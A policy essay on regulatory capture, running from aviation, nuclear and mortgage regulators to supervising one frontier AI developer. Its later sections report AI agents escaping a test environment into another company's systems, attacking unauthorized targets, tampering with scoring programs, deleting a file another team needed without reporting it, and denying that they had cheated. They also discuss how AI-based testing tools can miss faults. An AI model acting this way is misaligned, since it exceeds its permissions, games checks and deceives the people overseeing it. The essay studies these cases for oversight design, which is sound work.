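Understaffing can explain why a regulator fails to notice a danger, but not why it overrules the staff who did notice, as FAA managers did over the rudder cable. The managers may still have honestly judged the risk to be small.

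Deception is usually evidence against complete capture, since a company has less need to hide a danger from officials who would excuse it. Boeing's employees played down MCAS because they feared that the FAA would demand more certification work and training. But a company may also deceive a fairly friendly regulator if the truth would force the regulator to act. TEPCO could count on NISA's patience while the size of a possible tsunami was in doubt, but NISA would have found a written estimate of 15.7 metres much harder to ignore.

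Weak law and political pressure are alternative explanations to capture only if the firm did not cause them. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers the making of laws as well as their enforcement, so a firm that gets the legislature to write a weak statute can capture regulation without influencing any official at the agency. NISA's lack of power over old plants is partly an example of this. But if politicians press a regulator because they want jobs or cheap loans for voters, the firm may benefit without having caused the pressure.

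OFHEO's founding statute comes closest to meeting all three conditions. The public interest is fairly clear, because the law let the companies hold very little capital while taxpayers stood behind their debts. Fannie Mae's intent is clear from Daniel Mudd's memo about when it could write its own rules. This is better evidence than Olney's letter because Mudd was describing what had already happened, though executives can exaggerate their own influence. The main doubt is whether the company caused the law to be weak, since many members of Congress wanted cheap mortgages for their voters and might have passed a weak law anyway.

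By the same test, OFHEO itself was probably not captured in its last years, when it fined Fannie Mae and limited its growth. Becker's charge of disgraceful regulation omits these actions. Calling the whole arrangement captured would lead a reformer to distrust the agency's officials, when the more urgent problem was the law they had to work with.

The inquiry's documents show lobbying by the industry and leniency by NISA officials, but the officials also had their own reasons to be lenient, including their past assurances that the plants were safe. The utilities' lobbying plausibly caused an appreciable part of the leniency, which is all that Carpenter and Moss require, though it is much harder to say how large that part was.

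### Cases that are known because they failed

Few people outside the industries involved would have heard of MCAS, NISA or OFHEO's capital rules if nothing had gone wrong. These cases are therefore a poor guide to how often close relations between a regulator and a firm lead to disaster.

Suppose 100 regulators each oversee one dominant firm. Ten of them preside over a disaster, and inquiries find that eight of those ten were close to the firm. Whether this links closeness to disaster depends on how many of the other 90 were also close to their firms, which no one has investigated.

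| | Close regulators among the 90 without a disaster | Disaster rate, close regulators | Disaster rate, distant regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness makes no difference | 72 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |
| Closeness is dangerous | 18 | 8 of 26 (31%) | 2 of 74 (3%) |

Investigators also find more after an accident because they search harder. Firms that never had an accident may have memos as embarrassing as Mudd's in their files, but nobody has had the same reason to look for them.

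The same problem affects individual decisions. The House committee described two cases in which FAA managers overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour. Two such cases in four disputes would be much stronger evidence of capture than two in 200. The committee was looking for the causes of two crashes and had no reason to count the disputes.

Research meant to correct the exaggeration can also have a selection problem. Carpenter and Moss's book covers a range of agencies, mostly American, and its contributors found that capture was far from complete in each. But they did not choose those agencies at random either. The rotation study is better in this respect because it covers most of the banks in the programme, including the great majority that never failed.

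To sample single-firm regulators fairly, researchers would have to start by listing such agencies without regard to their safety records. For each agency, they could randomly select decisions on which the firm and the agency's own experts had disagreed. They would record who prevailed, what reasons the agency's managers gave and what contact those managers had had with the firm. The people judging those reasons should not know whether an accident followed. The agencies would also have to open their files before anything had gone wrong.

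## Staffing a regulator when the experts work for the firm

The FAA, NISA and OFHEO were all short of people who understood the firm's work as well as the firm did. In an industry with many firms, such as banking, an examiner who has been hard on one firm can later work for a competitor they haven't antagonized, which may value their knowledge of what examiners look for. When there is only one firm, nearly every career in the field outside the regulator involves working for the company the official has been regulating.

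### What the hope of a job does to officials

The usual fear about this revolving door is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. But firms also want people who know the rules and are good at their work, and officials can show both by being strict. The same incentive could lead officials to favour complicated rules, because employers will pay more for someone who understands them. Or job offers may matter little, and officials who come from an industry may be lenient because they already share its outlook.

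*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses the online CVs of 34,064 people who had worked for American bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector in the years and states with the most severe enforcement actions, such as ending a bank's deposit insurance. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left when their agency was being strict. This is only weak evidence against such favours, because the data do not link individual officials to decisions, and banks in trouble with regulators may hire more former regulators regardless of how those people behaved in office.

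*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) uses court files, which name the lawyers on each case, to examine individual conduct. It covers 336 lawyers at the SEC, the American securities regulator, who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts. About 31 percent of them later joined private law firms. Those who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. They had won larger damages, and their cases more often led to criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile for this kind of defence work had won 28 percent more in damages than those who joined a firm with a typical amount of it.

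On some measures, however, lawyers who left for these specialist firms had been softer if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their new firm already employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases in which the SEC had filed charges. Michael Smallberg, an investigator for a watchdog group, told The New York Times that the group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before charges were filed. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

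The best evidence of leniency comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide which inventions deserve a patent, and the law firms that file most of the applications like to hire former examiners. Within each technical field, the office assigns applications roughly at random, so an examiner can't simply pick a favoured firm's best ones. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners' later careers. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. Those patents seem worse than others, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often.

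An examiner who admired a firm's work might both approve more of its patents and want to work there, so Tabakovic and Wollmann also looked at firms that examiners might have hoped to join but did not. Examiners granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer. Those who later left also favoured firms near their old university, whereas examiners who stayed at the patent office did not. The favouritism was weaker in recessions, when fewer firms were hiring. Each result is hard to explain by admiration alone, though none requires an explicit bargain between an examiner and a firm.

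Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, studied the attitudes and conduct of Australian nursing-home inspectors. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry had less tough attitudes to enforcement, which fits the idea of a shared outlook. Those who hoped for a job in the industry identified with it more and had more sympathy for homes that struggled to meet the standards. But neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much of how strictly they enforced the rules.

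Makkai and Braithwaite also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency. Such departures can make an agency more lenient even if no inspector's attitude changes. If half of all recruits are tough, and 20 percent of tough inspectors leave each year but only 10 percent of the others do, then in the long run only a third of the staff will be tough.

### Why the results differ

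Of the four studies, only the patent study compares how the same official treated a future employer and other firms. An official can be strict in general and lenient towards one firm. For example, an examiner might approve 69 percent of applications from a firm they hope to join, but 60 percent of those from other firms. If that firm files one application in twenty, the examiner's overall approval rate is about 60.5 percent. The examiner would look strict beside colleagues who approve 65 percent of all applications, and comparing average approval rates would not reveal the leniency. But if there were only one firm, it would file all the applications, and the examiner would approve 69 percent of them.

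An official's strictness also matters differently depending on whether it hurts a likely future employer. An SEC lawyer who wins heavy damages hurts a company, but will probably go on to work for a law firm that defends many such companies and wants someone good at the work. A patent examiner who refuses an application disappoints the law firm that filed it, which might otherwise offer the examiner a job. SEC cases are also public, while patent examiners make many small decisions that busy supervisors mostly approve without close review.

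An inspector at a single-firm regulator is closer to the patent examiner's position, since the firm that might hire the inspector is also the one harmed by every refusal. A sensible firm may still want to hire its most capable critic. But nobody has tested these ideas on a regulator with only one firm, and the nursing-home results suggest that officials who hope for a job may not act on that hope.

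### Higher pay and cooling-off periods

The simplest remedy is to pay officials more, so they have less reason to leave. A patent examiner typically earns about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. Giving 100 specialists an extra $100,000 each would cost a safety regulator $10 million a year, little compared with the cost of grounding an airliner or rebuilding a reactor.

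Higher pay has not been enough to keep staff at American bank regulators. Since 1989, several federal banking agencies have been free to pay more than the ordinary civil-service scale. Yet Lucca and colleagues found that about 88 percent of people who started at a bank regulator in 1988 stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. The best educated left soonest, and departures rose in good times, when banks were hiring. The agencies might have lost even more people on lower pay, but a regulator that oversees one rich firm should expect the firm to match any pay rise.

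Governments can also restrict what officials do after they leave. American law bars former officials for life from representing a private party in a specific matter that they handled in government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*. Certain senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for one year after leaving, and very senior ones may not for two years. Former officials can still take a job with a company they regulated and advise it behind the scenes.

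The one-year ban applies once an official's basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used the payroll records of 22 million federal employees to see whether people avoided crossing it. They found that salaries clustered just below the threshold at 33 agencies, and they estimate that about half the staff there gave up pay, 7.4 percent on average, to keep their outside job options open. The SEC was exempt until 2013, and the clustering appeared there only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers who were already above the threshold then increased their enforcement work.

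This suggests that the hope of an outside job had made those lawyers more lenient, whereas deHaan and colleagues had found that lawyers who left the same agency were tougher. Both findings could be right, because former officials can sell their skill or their contacts. A ban on approaching the old agency makes contacts less valuable but mostly preserves the value of skill, so lawyers would have less reason to cultivate friends and more reason to win cases.

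A former official's contacts may also help their new employer. Emery and Faccio found in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* that one in three American public companies employed a former regulator. Companies more prone to cheating received fewer fines after hiring one. A cooling-off period can delay this help even if it does not change how officials behave while in government.

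In Kalmenovitz and colleagues' model, extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5 percent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 percent. Some officials would also keep their salaries below the threshold to avoid the ban. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC during the 2008 financial crisis, wanted to ban regulators for life from working for institutions they had regulated. Under such a ban, a bank examiner could still work for thousands of other banks, but an engineer who had inspected the only firm in an industry would have to leave the field. Few good engineers would take the inspection job if that were the condition.

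A single-firm regulator could instead impose a shorter ban on joining the firm and keep paying former staff while it lasts. If its specialists stay for four years on average, a year of pay after they leave adds a quarter to their salary costs. Makkai and Braithwaite oppose restrictions on moving between agency and industry because they think capture depends more on an inspector's situation than on the inspector's career.

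### Inspectors who live near the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally keeps its resident inspectors at one plant for no more than seven years before moving them. That gives them time to learn the plant, and an inspector who annoys the plant's managers still has a next job within the agency.

Moving inspectors is expensive for the NRC and hard on their families, and each new resident has to learn the plant from scratch. Resident inspectors can also miss a danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had continued for years while resident inspectors were at the plant.

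The NRC can move people among more than fifty sites. An agency that regulates only one firm could get some of the same benefit by being part of a larger regulator, as ITER's inspectors are in France.

### Experts who work for neither the firm nor the regulator

France used to keep most of its nuclear expertise in a separate public institute, the IRSN. The institute had about 1,700 employees, more than three times as many as the regulator, ASN. It assessed companies' safety cases, did its own research and published its opinions, and ASN then made the decisions. A specialist in reactor physics or earthquakes could therefore spend a whole career in public service without working for a nuclear operator. The institute cost nearly €300 million a year, but that also paid for monitoring radiation in the environment and studying its effects on patients and workers.

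In 2023 the French government proposed merging the institute into the regulator, arguing that this would speed up decisions as the country prepared to build new reactors. Parliament refused at first but passed the merger in 2024, and it took effect in January 2025. The institute's unions objected that experts who worked for the decision-makers would find it harder to contradict them. In an early test, the exemption for ITER's vacuum vessel, the merged regulator published its experts' doubts four months before its commissioners took a more favourable view, so outsiders could see the difference. One case can't show whether experts will remain as frank about a power reactor that the government badly wants.

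A separate institute does not guarantee independent judgement. Japan's institute, JNES, reportedly copied inspection procedures from the companies' drafts. France's institute had its own research programme, so its experts could learn things the operators had not told them.

Regulators can also hire contractors to answer a particular question. Fannie Mae's repeated objections to OFHEO's consultants suggest the company thought they mattered. But in a field with one dominant firm, most contractors want that firm's business too, and it can usually offer far more work than the agency. An agency can refuse to use anyone who works for the firm, though the best contractors may then choose the firm. The NRC partly avoids this problem by using national laboratories owned by the US government.

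Contractors also take their knowledge with them when they leave. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief on AI regulation, von Knebel warns that bringing in temporary expertise without building it up inside the agency can increase dependence. The same applies to secondments, in which a company lends its staff to the government for a year or two. Seconded staff bring recent knowledge, but they know they will return to the company.

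Foreign experts, like the European engineers who reviewed the 737 MAX, have fewer ties to the firm. A regulator can borrow them only if another country has the technology, and the firm or its government may object to showing them secret designs.

The remaining option is to pay someone to challenge the firm. Many American states fund an office that argues for consumers when a power or gas company asks for higher prices. Its lawyers, accountants and engineers can demand documents and cross-examine the company's witnesses. California's utilities regulator can also order a company to pay the costs of an outside group that contributed substantially to a decision. Von Knebel reports that Canada's energy regulator funds non-profit groups and individuals to prepare evidence about proposed projects and take part in hearings.

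These schemes come close to what Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, and they give households some of the expertise that a large industrial customer would have. They also create another employer, so an accountant who is good at finding inflated costs can build a career on it without ever working for the utility. An office that cost $5 million a year in a state with five million customers would add a dollar a year to each customer's bill.

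Consumer advocates are less suited to safety. An advocate whose job is to keep bills low may oppose spending on stronger pipes, and the people most at risk from an accident may not be customers. A safety regulator would need to fund a separate group to find dangers, and give that group access to the firm's technical records. An advisory panel is cheaper, but industry can easily dominate one. The European Union's expert group on AI ethics had only four ethicists among its 52 members, and one participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight", according to von Knebel.

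### Public AI bodies in late 2026

Governments that want to test advanced AI models have to recruit from a small group of researchers, many of whom work for the companies that build the models. The UK AI Security Institute is among the largest public bodies doing this work. It had roughly 100 employees in May, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute says on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy and operations teams.

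In a job advert copied by Jobs Radar, the institute says most of its offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a pension contribution of 28.97 percent of basic pay. Basic pay is only part of the salary, and if it made up half of a £145,000 offer, the pension would add about £21,000. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, and they also give staff shares that can be worth more than the salary.

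Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) observe in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the AI Security Institute has nevertheless brought top technical talent into government. One researcher, Davies, whose team simulates attacks on AI systems, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco. Part of the attraction may be that staff can look for weaknesses in several companies' models, which they could not do at any single company. The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts. However, some posts may need the highest level of security clearance, which usually requires ten years' residence in Britain, according to the institute's careers page.

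Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders came from AI developers. Jade Leung, who used to lead OpenAI's governance team, was the institute's chief technology officer and became its vice-chair in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their experience is a large part of what makes the institute useful. The evidence from nursing homes suggests that this experience might also affect their attitudes, but it gives little reason to expect a change in how they test models.

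People also move from government to the developers. In a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, objected to Matt Clifford accepting what Onwurah called a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. ARIA does not regulate Anthropic, but Onwurah saw a clear conflict of interest and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information that Clifford obtained through ARIA.

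The British government is also turning to OpenAI and Anthropic, which will together provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). Von Knebel warns that regulators can come to rely on such partnerships for funding and equipment.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known until 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the Commerce Department. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024. At $250,000 a person for pay and overheads, that would support 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. The institute's first head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had led a research team at OpenAI, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, went to work for Anthropic in 2025.

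The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, had more than 125 staff in 2025, whose duties also include promoting AI research and the use of AI by European businesses. It has hired technical specialists on temporary contracts and generally requires them to be EU citizens, which rules out most of the British and American researchers who know the leading models best. EU law fills some of the gaps by providing for a panel of independent scientists, who may not work for the developers. For now, specialists whose contracts end can look for work at several competing developers, including ones whose models they never examined.

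## Supervising one frontier AI developer

Competition among AI developers gives regulators a pool of people to hire. It also lets them use each company's results to judge what the others could achieve, and it gives each company a reason to dispute its rivals' claims. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that five to ten American companies are building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. That number could fall to one if a company pulled far ahead or if governments merged the existing efforts.

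### What supervision rests on today

Binding American rules on frontier AI come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will test for and limit severe risks, report serious incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

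The European Union's AI Act covers the same companies, which can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code also relies on safety frameworks, which developers send to the EU AI Office with a report on each new model's risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around such documents.

Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies' promises but not check whether the companies keep them. If an incident has a victim outside the company, regulators may hear about it from someone other than the developer. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) describes how, in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, regulators would probably have depended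 on OpenAI or one of its employees to tell them.

Public institutes test models themselves, but only with the developers' consent. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes tests on an OpenAI model before its release. The institute tested the model without the cyber classifiers that are meant to block such attacks. It found that GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorized targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. Customers can't buy a version without these classifiers, so the institute needed OpenAI's help to find this out.

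OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The signatories have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the accord as "police yourselves". An auditor can find things that a company would not have reported, but under the accord each company hires its own auditor.

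*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would go further, though none is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act would leave testing to independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. The table shows what the developer would still control under each arrangement.

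| Arrangement | Main requirement | What the regulator would still need from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Evidence that it follows its framework, and news of incidents with no outside victim |
| Illinois law | The same, with yearly audits from 2028 | The records that auditors examine |
| EU code of practice | Framework and risk reports to the AI Office | Most of the test results behind the reports |
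| Voluntary testing | None | Early access, and versions without safeguards |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Outside verification, but no binding federal safety standards | Access to unreleased models |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Approval before release | News of how it uses models it has not released |
| SAFE AI Act (proposed) | Government tests before internal or public use | Training records and explanations of new methods |

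The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce the regulator's dependence, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's capabilities grow, which requires some way to measure them.

None of these bills would override stronger state laws. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought this provision made it worse than nothing as written. The provision would matter even more with a single developer, because a state regulator could be the only agency besides the federal regulator able to give a second opinion, as the SEC did on Fannie Mae's accounts.

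### What rivals supply

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat, covering 20 models in 25 scenarios. The company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the agent's work. In one scenario the agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and filed no report.

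OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. If Google were the only developer, a regulator might see the fall from 62.8 to 8.0 percent as a great success, and Google could claim that nobody knew how to do better. OpenAI's lower rate disproves that claim, just as Severn Trent's four-star rating shows what other English water companies could achieve.

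But a ranking can't show that the best model is safe enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most denied it when asked. Outside testers like Gray Swan also mostly see models that companies have already released.

Rivals can also supply figures that outsiders can't collect. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published internal measurements of thirteen models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and proposed using them to set limits on AI development (Pachocki, 2026). He chose perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It reflects pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to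 go below a certain perplexity until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

OpenAI's leaders followed on 30 November with a broader call for limits, *People must remain in control of the future*. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results.

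OpenAI's models support the first objection. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining results but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Models with the same perplexity still improved over time, about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If that also held for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

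Comparing companies is also difficult because perplexity is usually an average per token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, with a total error of 900. If one company's software splits the file into 1,200 tokens and the other's into 1,500, their average errors are 0.75 and 0.60. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second company, though neither model is better. Davidmanheim (2026) raised this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day OpenAI published its figures, noting that Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would fix the problem.

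Outsiders had made some of the main objections before Anthropic replied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, had already pointed out that perplexity covers only pretraining. OpenAI had measured its models on its own private code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. But outsiders could not supply a second company's data, which can help show whether such an acceleration is common to the industry or specific to OpenAI or its test.

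OpenAI gave competitors a clearer view of its progress by publishing the figures. A sole developer would not have that worry, so it could publish more with less risk to its business. But it would also have no competitor whose disclosures could embarrass it into publishing. Mowshowitz had publicly called on Anthropic to follow OpenAI's example, and Anthropic did so within the week.

### Regulating the company or the model

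Kaplan's first objection resembles an older objection to rules based on computing power. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that such thresholds soon stop reflecting how dangerous a model is. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, was almost certainly below the threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, because it had learned to reason at length before answering.

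They would apply the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, and would regulate the company's conduct as well as its models. The rules could then cover risks that no test of a finished model would reveal, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system. They also think dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, before a model is ready for sale.

This approach suits a single developer because it is clear whom the rules cover, and regulators could write them to fit that company's methods. But only that company would know from experience whether a proposed rule was workable, and it could exaggerate how hard the rule would be to follow.

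In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for giving officials wide powers to gather information and considerable discretion over how to use it. Wills would allow this only where the goal is important enough to justify the risks of discretion, supervision could achieve it, and no other kind of regulation can. Wills thinks frontier AI meets these conditions.

With one developer, the first condition is easier to meet, because a regulator can't set targets from other companies' results. The second is harder, because discretion over one prestigious company carries a greater risk of cultural capture. The third depends on whether the agency can hire people who understand the company's work. The Independent Water Commission's supervisors could at least check their judgement by comparing companies.

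Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts were mainly concerned that companies would obtain weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies setting the policy agenda, 13 mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, nine the management of information, and seven cultural capture through the companies' high status.

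These interviews show which kinds of influence experts fear, but they don't measure how much each has changed policy. Since then, the White House accord has left much of the checking to companies, but Congress is considering much stricter bills than it was in 2024. A single developer would probably have its greatest influence over research, because academics who wanted to study the best models would have only one company to ask for access. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for the field and more technical expertise in government and civil society, both of which would be harder to build up after a merger.

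### A company far ahead

If one company's models were a year ahead of everyone else's, regulators could still compare it with its rivals, but only after a year's delay. If the leader's model cheated in 6 percent of runs a year ago, and a rival's equally capable model now cheats in 1 percent, the leader could probably have done better. But by the time regulators could make that comparison, the leader would be using a more powerful model that no rival could match.

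Rivals would still employ people who understood most of the technology. A regulator could hire those people, and the rivals would have a commercial reason to challenge the leader's claims. But rivals and their staff would know less about the leader's newest methods, where a regulator would need the most help.

The independent verification organisations in two of the bills would become less independent if there were only one developer to verify. A verifier whose only client leaves after a harsh report loses all its income, rather than the fifth it would lose if it had five equally large clients. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the verifier and paying it from a fee on the developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with only about five developers, government assessments could already be faster and more independent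 than private ones, an argument that is stronger when there is only one developer.

Sanctions would be more credible than in the water industry, because a regulator that blocks a company's next model leaves the current one running, and customers lose an improvement rather than a service. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks already rely on would be much harder. The company could also keep using a blocked model internally, including to develop the next one. The MONITOR Act requires approval for release, so a company with a large lead might be content to wait for approval. The SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use as well.

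### A merged national project

Supporters of merging a country's AI efforts hope to end the race among its companies and to protect the technology in one place. Forethought tentatively opposed a merger, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A merger would deprive the regulator of the most useful developers to compare and leave their engineers working for one employer. Foreign projects would probably be secret, which would make them hard to use for comparison. The merged project could keep two teams and let the regulator compare them, as ORR compares Network Rail's regions, but this would not reveal mistakes in methods that headquarters required both teams to use. If the government classified the work, outside groups such as Gray Swan could no longer test the models or publish what they found.

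The government would own or direct the project and also regulate it, as FHFA does with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Even with full access to the models, evaluators might, like NISA, find it hard to challenge a project their own ministers were promoting. Fines would only move public money from one account to another, so the regulator would need the power to stop a stage of the work or have managers removed. Ministers would be tempted to overrule the regulator if they believed another country was about to overtake theirs.

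A national project would have an advantage for supervision because it would have no shareholders who gained from a fast release, and the legislature could make disclosure to the regulator a condition of the project's budget. How much this helped would depend on whether legislators wanted safety more than speed.

### A joint international project

The most ambitious proposals would make one international laboratory the only place allowed to build advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that member states ban such work everywhere else. If the ban held, it would end the race to build advanced AI, but it would also leave regulators with only older models to compare with the laboratory's.

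The members could provide some of the missing scrutiny. Each would have its own experts and reasons to distrust the others, which might create the healthy tension that GAO wanted among the mortgage companies. But if all the members expected to benefit from the next model, they would also share an interest in approving it. A secretariat that controlled access to the technical records could also become the members' only source of information.

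The founding treaty of a joint AI project would determine whether anyone outside the project could stop it, as the host country's regulator can at ITER but not at CERN. Even a regulator with that power would find it harder to refuse the AI project than a fusion experiment if the project's models ran much of its members' economies.

A host regulator would also have less physical control over a model than over a reactor. ITER can't move its vacuum vessel to another country, but a laboratory could copy a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) to a data centre abroad. The treaty would therefore need to require the host's permission to copy the weights, as well as to train or release a model.

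### When the regulator's tools run on the developer's models

Evaluators increasingly use AI to test AI. To test GPT-6 Astra, the AI Security Institute used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario. This let the institute see how the model would attack other systems without endangering real ones. But if only one company built models good enough to run these simulations, evaluators would have to use that company's own models to test it.

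That would make the regulator dependent on the developer in a new way. The developer could change the model behind the tool, limit its use or raise its price. If the tool ran on the developer's servers, the developer might also see the tests in advance. A regulator could avoid these problems by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, if the law gave it the right to one.

A fixed copy would still share the blind spots of the model it was testing if the developer had trained both in similar ways. Suppose a new model has twelve dangerous faults, and none of the company's models can recognise four of them. Two teams using those models each find six of the other eight. If their searches are independent, they will have four or five faults in common, and the overlap method described for Boeing's inspectors will give an estimated total of about eight. The teams would reasonably think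 they had found nearly all the faults, even though they had missed the four that the models could not recognise.

Open-weight models from other developers would help, because the regulator can keep them without anyone's permission. A weaker model can still check whether an agent deleted a file or broke into a computer, but it may not detect a subtle flaw in a long piece of research. The regulator should therefore plant known faults in some of the material it checks, to measure what its tools miss. This test would be more convincing if human experts designed the faults without using the company's models.

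### Safeguards and their records elsewhere

Hold points have the best record among the safeguards in these cases, because of ASN's refusal to lift one at ITER in 2022. An AI developer could sensibly face them before a very large training run, before internal use of the finished model and before release. At each point, the developer would have to show that it had met conditions set in advance. Pachocki's proposal has a similar structure, but it relies on developers to keep their commitments to one another. A single developer could make such commitments only to the regulator.

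A hold point only works if the regulator can judge the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a testing requirement binds only as far as the agency has the capacity to carry it out. If a release can go ahead unless the agency objects by a deadline, the developer gains from keeping the agency short of staff, as Fannie Mae did with OFHEO. If every release needs approval, the developer has a reason to want more staff at the agency, but it may instead press the agency to delegate the work, as the FAA delegated work to Boeing. The law should therefore limit how much of an approval the agency can delegate.

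A second evaluation team has worked well when it had a different employer from the first, as with federal bank examiners and the European engineers who reviewed the 737 MAX. The UK's AI Security Institute could do the same for American models, some of which it already tests. Its main weakness is that developers can withhold access, whereas the European aviation regulator could keep Boeing out of a large market. Two teams in the same agency would be a weaker check, but still useful if both tested the same model and neither saw the other's results before finishing its own tests.

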